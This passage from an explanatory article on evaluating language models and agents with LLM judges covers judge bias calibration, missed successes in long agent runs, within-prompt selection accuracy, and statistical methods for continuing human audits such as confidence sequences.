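Here θ is a model's score according to people, c measures how strongly the judge responds to differences in that score, and h is a bias that depends on features such as length and formatting. Software estimates c and h from comparisons between older models, then finds the θ that best fits the judge's verdicts on a new model.

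On Chatbot Arena data, this method predicted the human scores better than the competing methods. But the new model's score inherits the uncertainty in the older models' scores, which more verdicts from judges can't remove. The method also assumes that c and h stay the same for the new model. If a judge favors a new model from its own family for reasons that the features don't capture, only human votes on that model can reveal the bias.

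Long agent runs cause a similar problem within a single benchmark. An agent is a model that carries out a task through many actions, and the judge reads the record of those actions. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of three judges of web agents. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of runs, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. An agent that needs many actions to succeed would therefore score far too low. Length may not be the cause, since long runs may also involve harder tasks.

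Ameur and colleagues then simulated a benchmark with four agents. Correcting every agent's score with the same two error rates never produced the right ranking in 250 attempts, and one agent's score was off by 24.5 points on average. The correction already used the exact average error rates, so a larger calibration set would not have helped.

Asking the judge several times isn't a reliable fix either. If it recognises a long success 30% of the time, the majority of three independent verdicts will do so only 22% of the time.

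Another option is to measure the error rates separately for each kind of run. The team tried this with 48 combinations of length, task type and tool use, but many combinations had too few labels. Even with 4,800 calibration labels, the average error was 7.7 points. Having people check a random 12% of the runs under evaluation reduced this error to about 2 points.

### Good correlation, bad choices

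A judge can be useful for averages and still be poor at choosing the best of several answers to one prompt. Landesberg tested this on 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts with four answers each. GPT-5's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. GPT-5 picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Its picks achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have.

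The overall correlation is higher because some prompts get good answers from every model and others get bad ones. About three quarters of the variation in the judge's scores, and slightly more in the reference scores, came from differences between prompts. Recognising that a prompt is difficult raises the overall correlation but doesn't help anyone choose between answers to that prompt.

The distinction also matters for comparing models. If two models answer the same prompts, the difficulty of each prompt cancels out of the difference between their scores. The relevant correlation is then roughly 0.27, so the automated score helps only as much as adding about 8% more human labels would, compared with 28% more when estimating one model's average. A team comparing models should therefore calculate r from the differences between their scores.

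Part of the problem was that GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so two thirds of the pairs were ties. Landesberg then showed GPT-5 two answers together and asked which was better. On a matched set of pairs, ties fell from 60% to 4%, and the share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21% to 61%. The set included 500 easy pairs with a deliberately bad answer, which raises both figures. The gain was also less certain when the judge had to choose among four answers under a fixed budget.

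### Auditing the judge over time

Ameur and colleagues recommend a continuing audit instead of a single calibration set. Software sends a random sample of each agent's current runs to people to label and calculates the score with the weighted formula above, so the labels always describe the runs under evaluation. Every run needs some chance of selection, including the ones where the judge is confident.

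The team also tested sending human reviewers a larger share of the runs whose outcome is hard to predict. Uniform sampling had only about 8% more variance than the ideal allocation, so simple random audits are a good default here as well.

People who monitor an audit tend to check the results repeatedly and stop when they seem clear. This invalidates ordinary confidence intervals, because each check is another chance for the interval to miss the true score. When Ameur and colleagues recalculated a 95% interval after each of 3,000 runs, it contained the true score at every check in only 53.5% of their simulations.

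A confidence sequence avoids this. For every possible score, software keeps a measure of the evidence against it, which starts at 1 and tends to grow when the labels contradict that score. The measure for the true score doesn't tend to grow, and it has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. Software can therefore rule out any score as soon as its measure reaches 20. In 99.5% of the simulations, the remaining scores included the true one at every look, but the intervals were wider.

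The guarantee applies to one unchanged agent on independently drawn tasks. Updating the agent requires a new audit, although the old labels may still help predict the new ones. Ten tasks from the same software repository are also less informative than ten from different repositories. In a simulation with eight equally good agents and ten tasks from each of 40 repositories, an analysis that treated all 400 tasks as independent found a false difference 18.8% of the time. Accounting for which tasks shared a repository reduced this to 3.5%.

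For example, a company might have people check 100 of its 2,000 weekly runs (5%). If the correlation between the judge's scores and people's is 0.7, an ordinary confidence interval has a margin of about 7 points after one week and 3.5 after four, and a confidence sequence is wider. The company could notice within a week or two that the judge had started to miss most successful long runs. A drift of 2 points would take months to detect, and the company will probably have replaced the agent by then.
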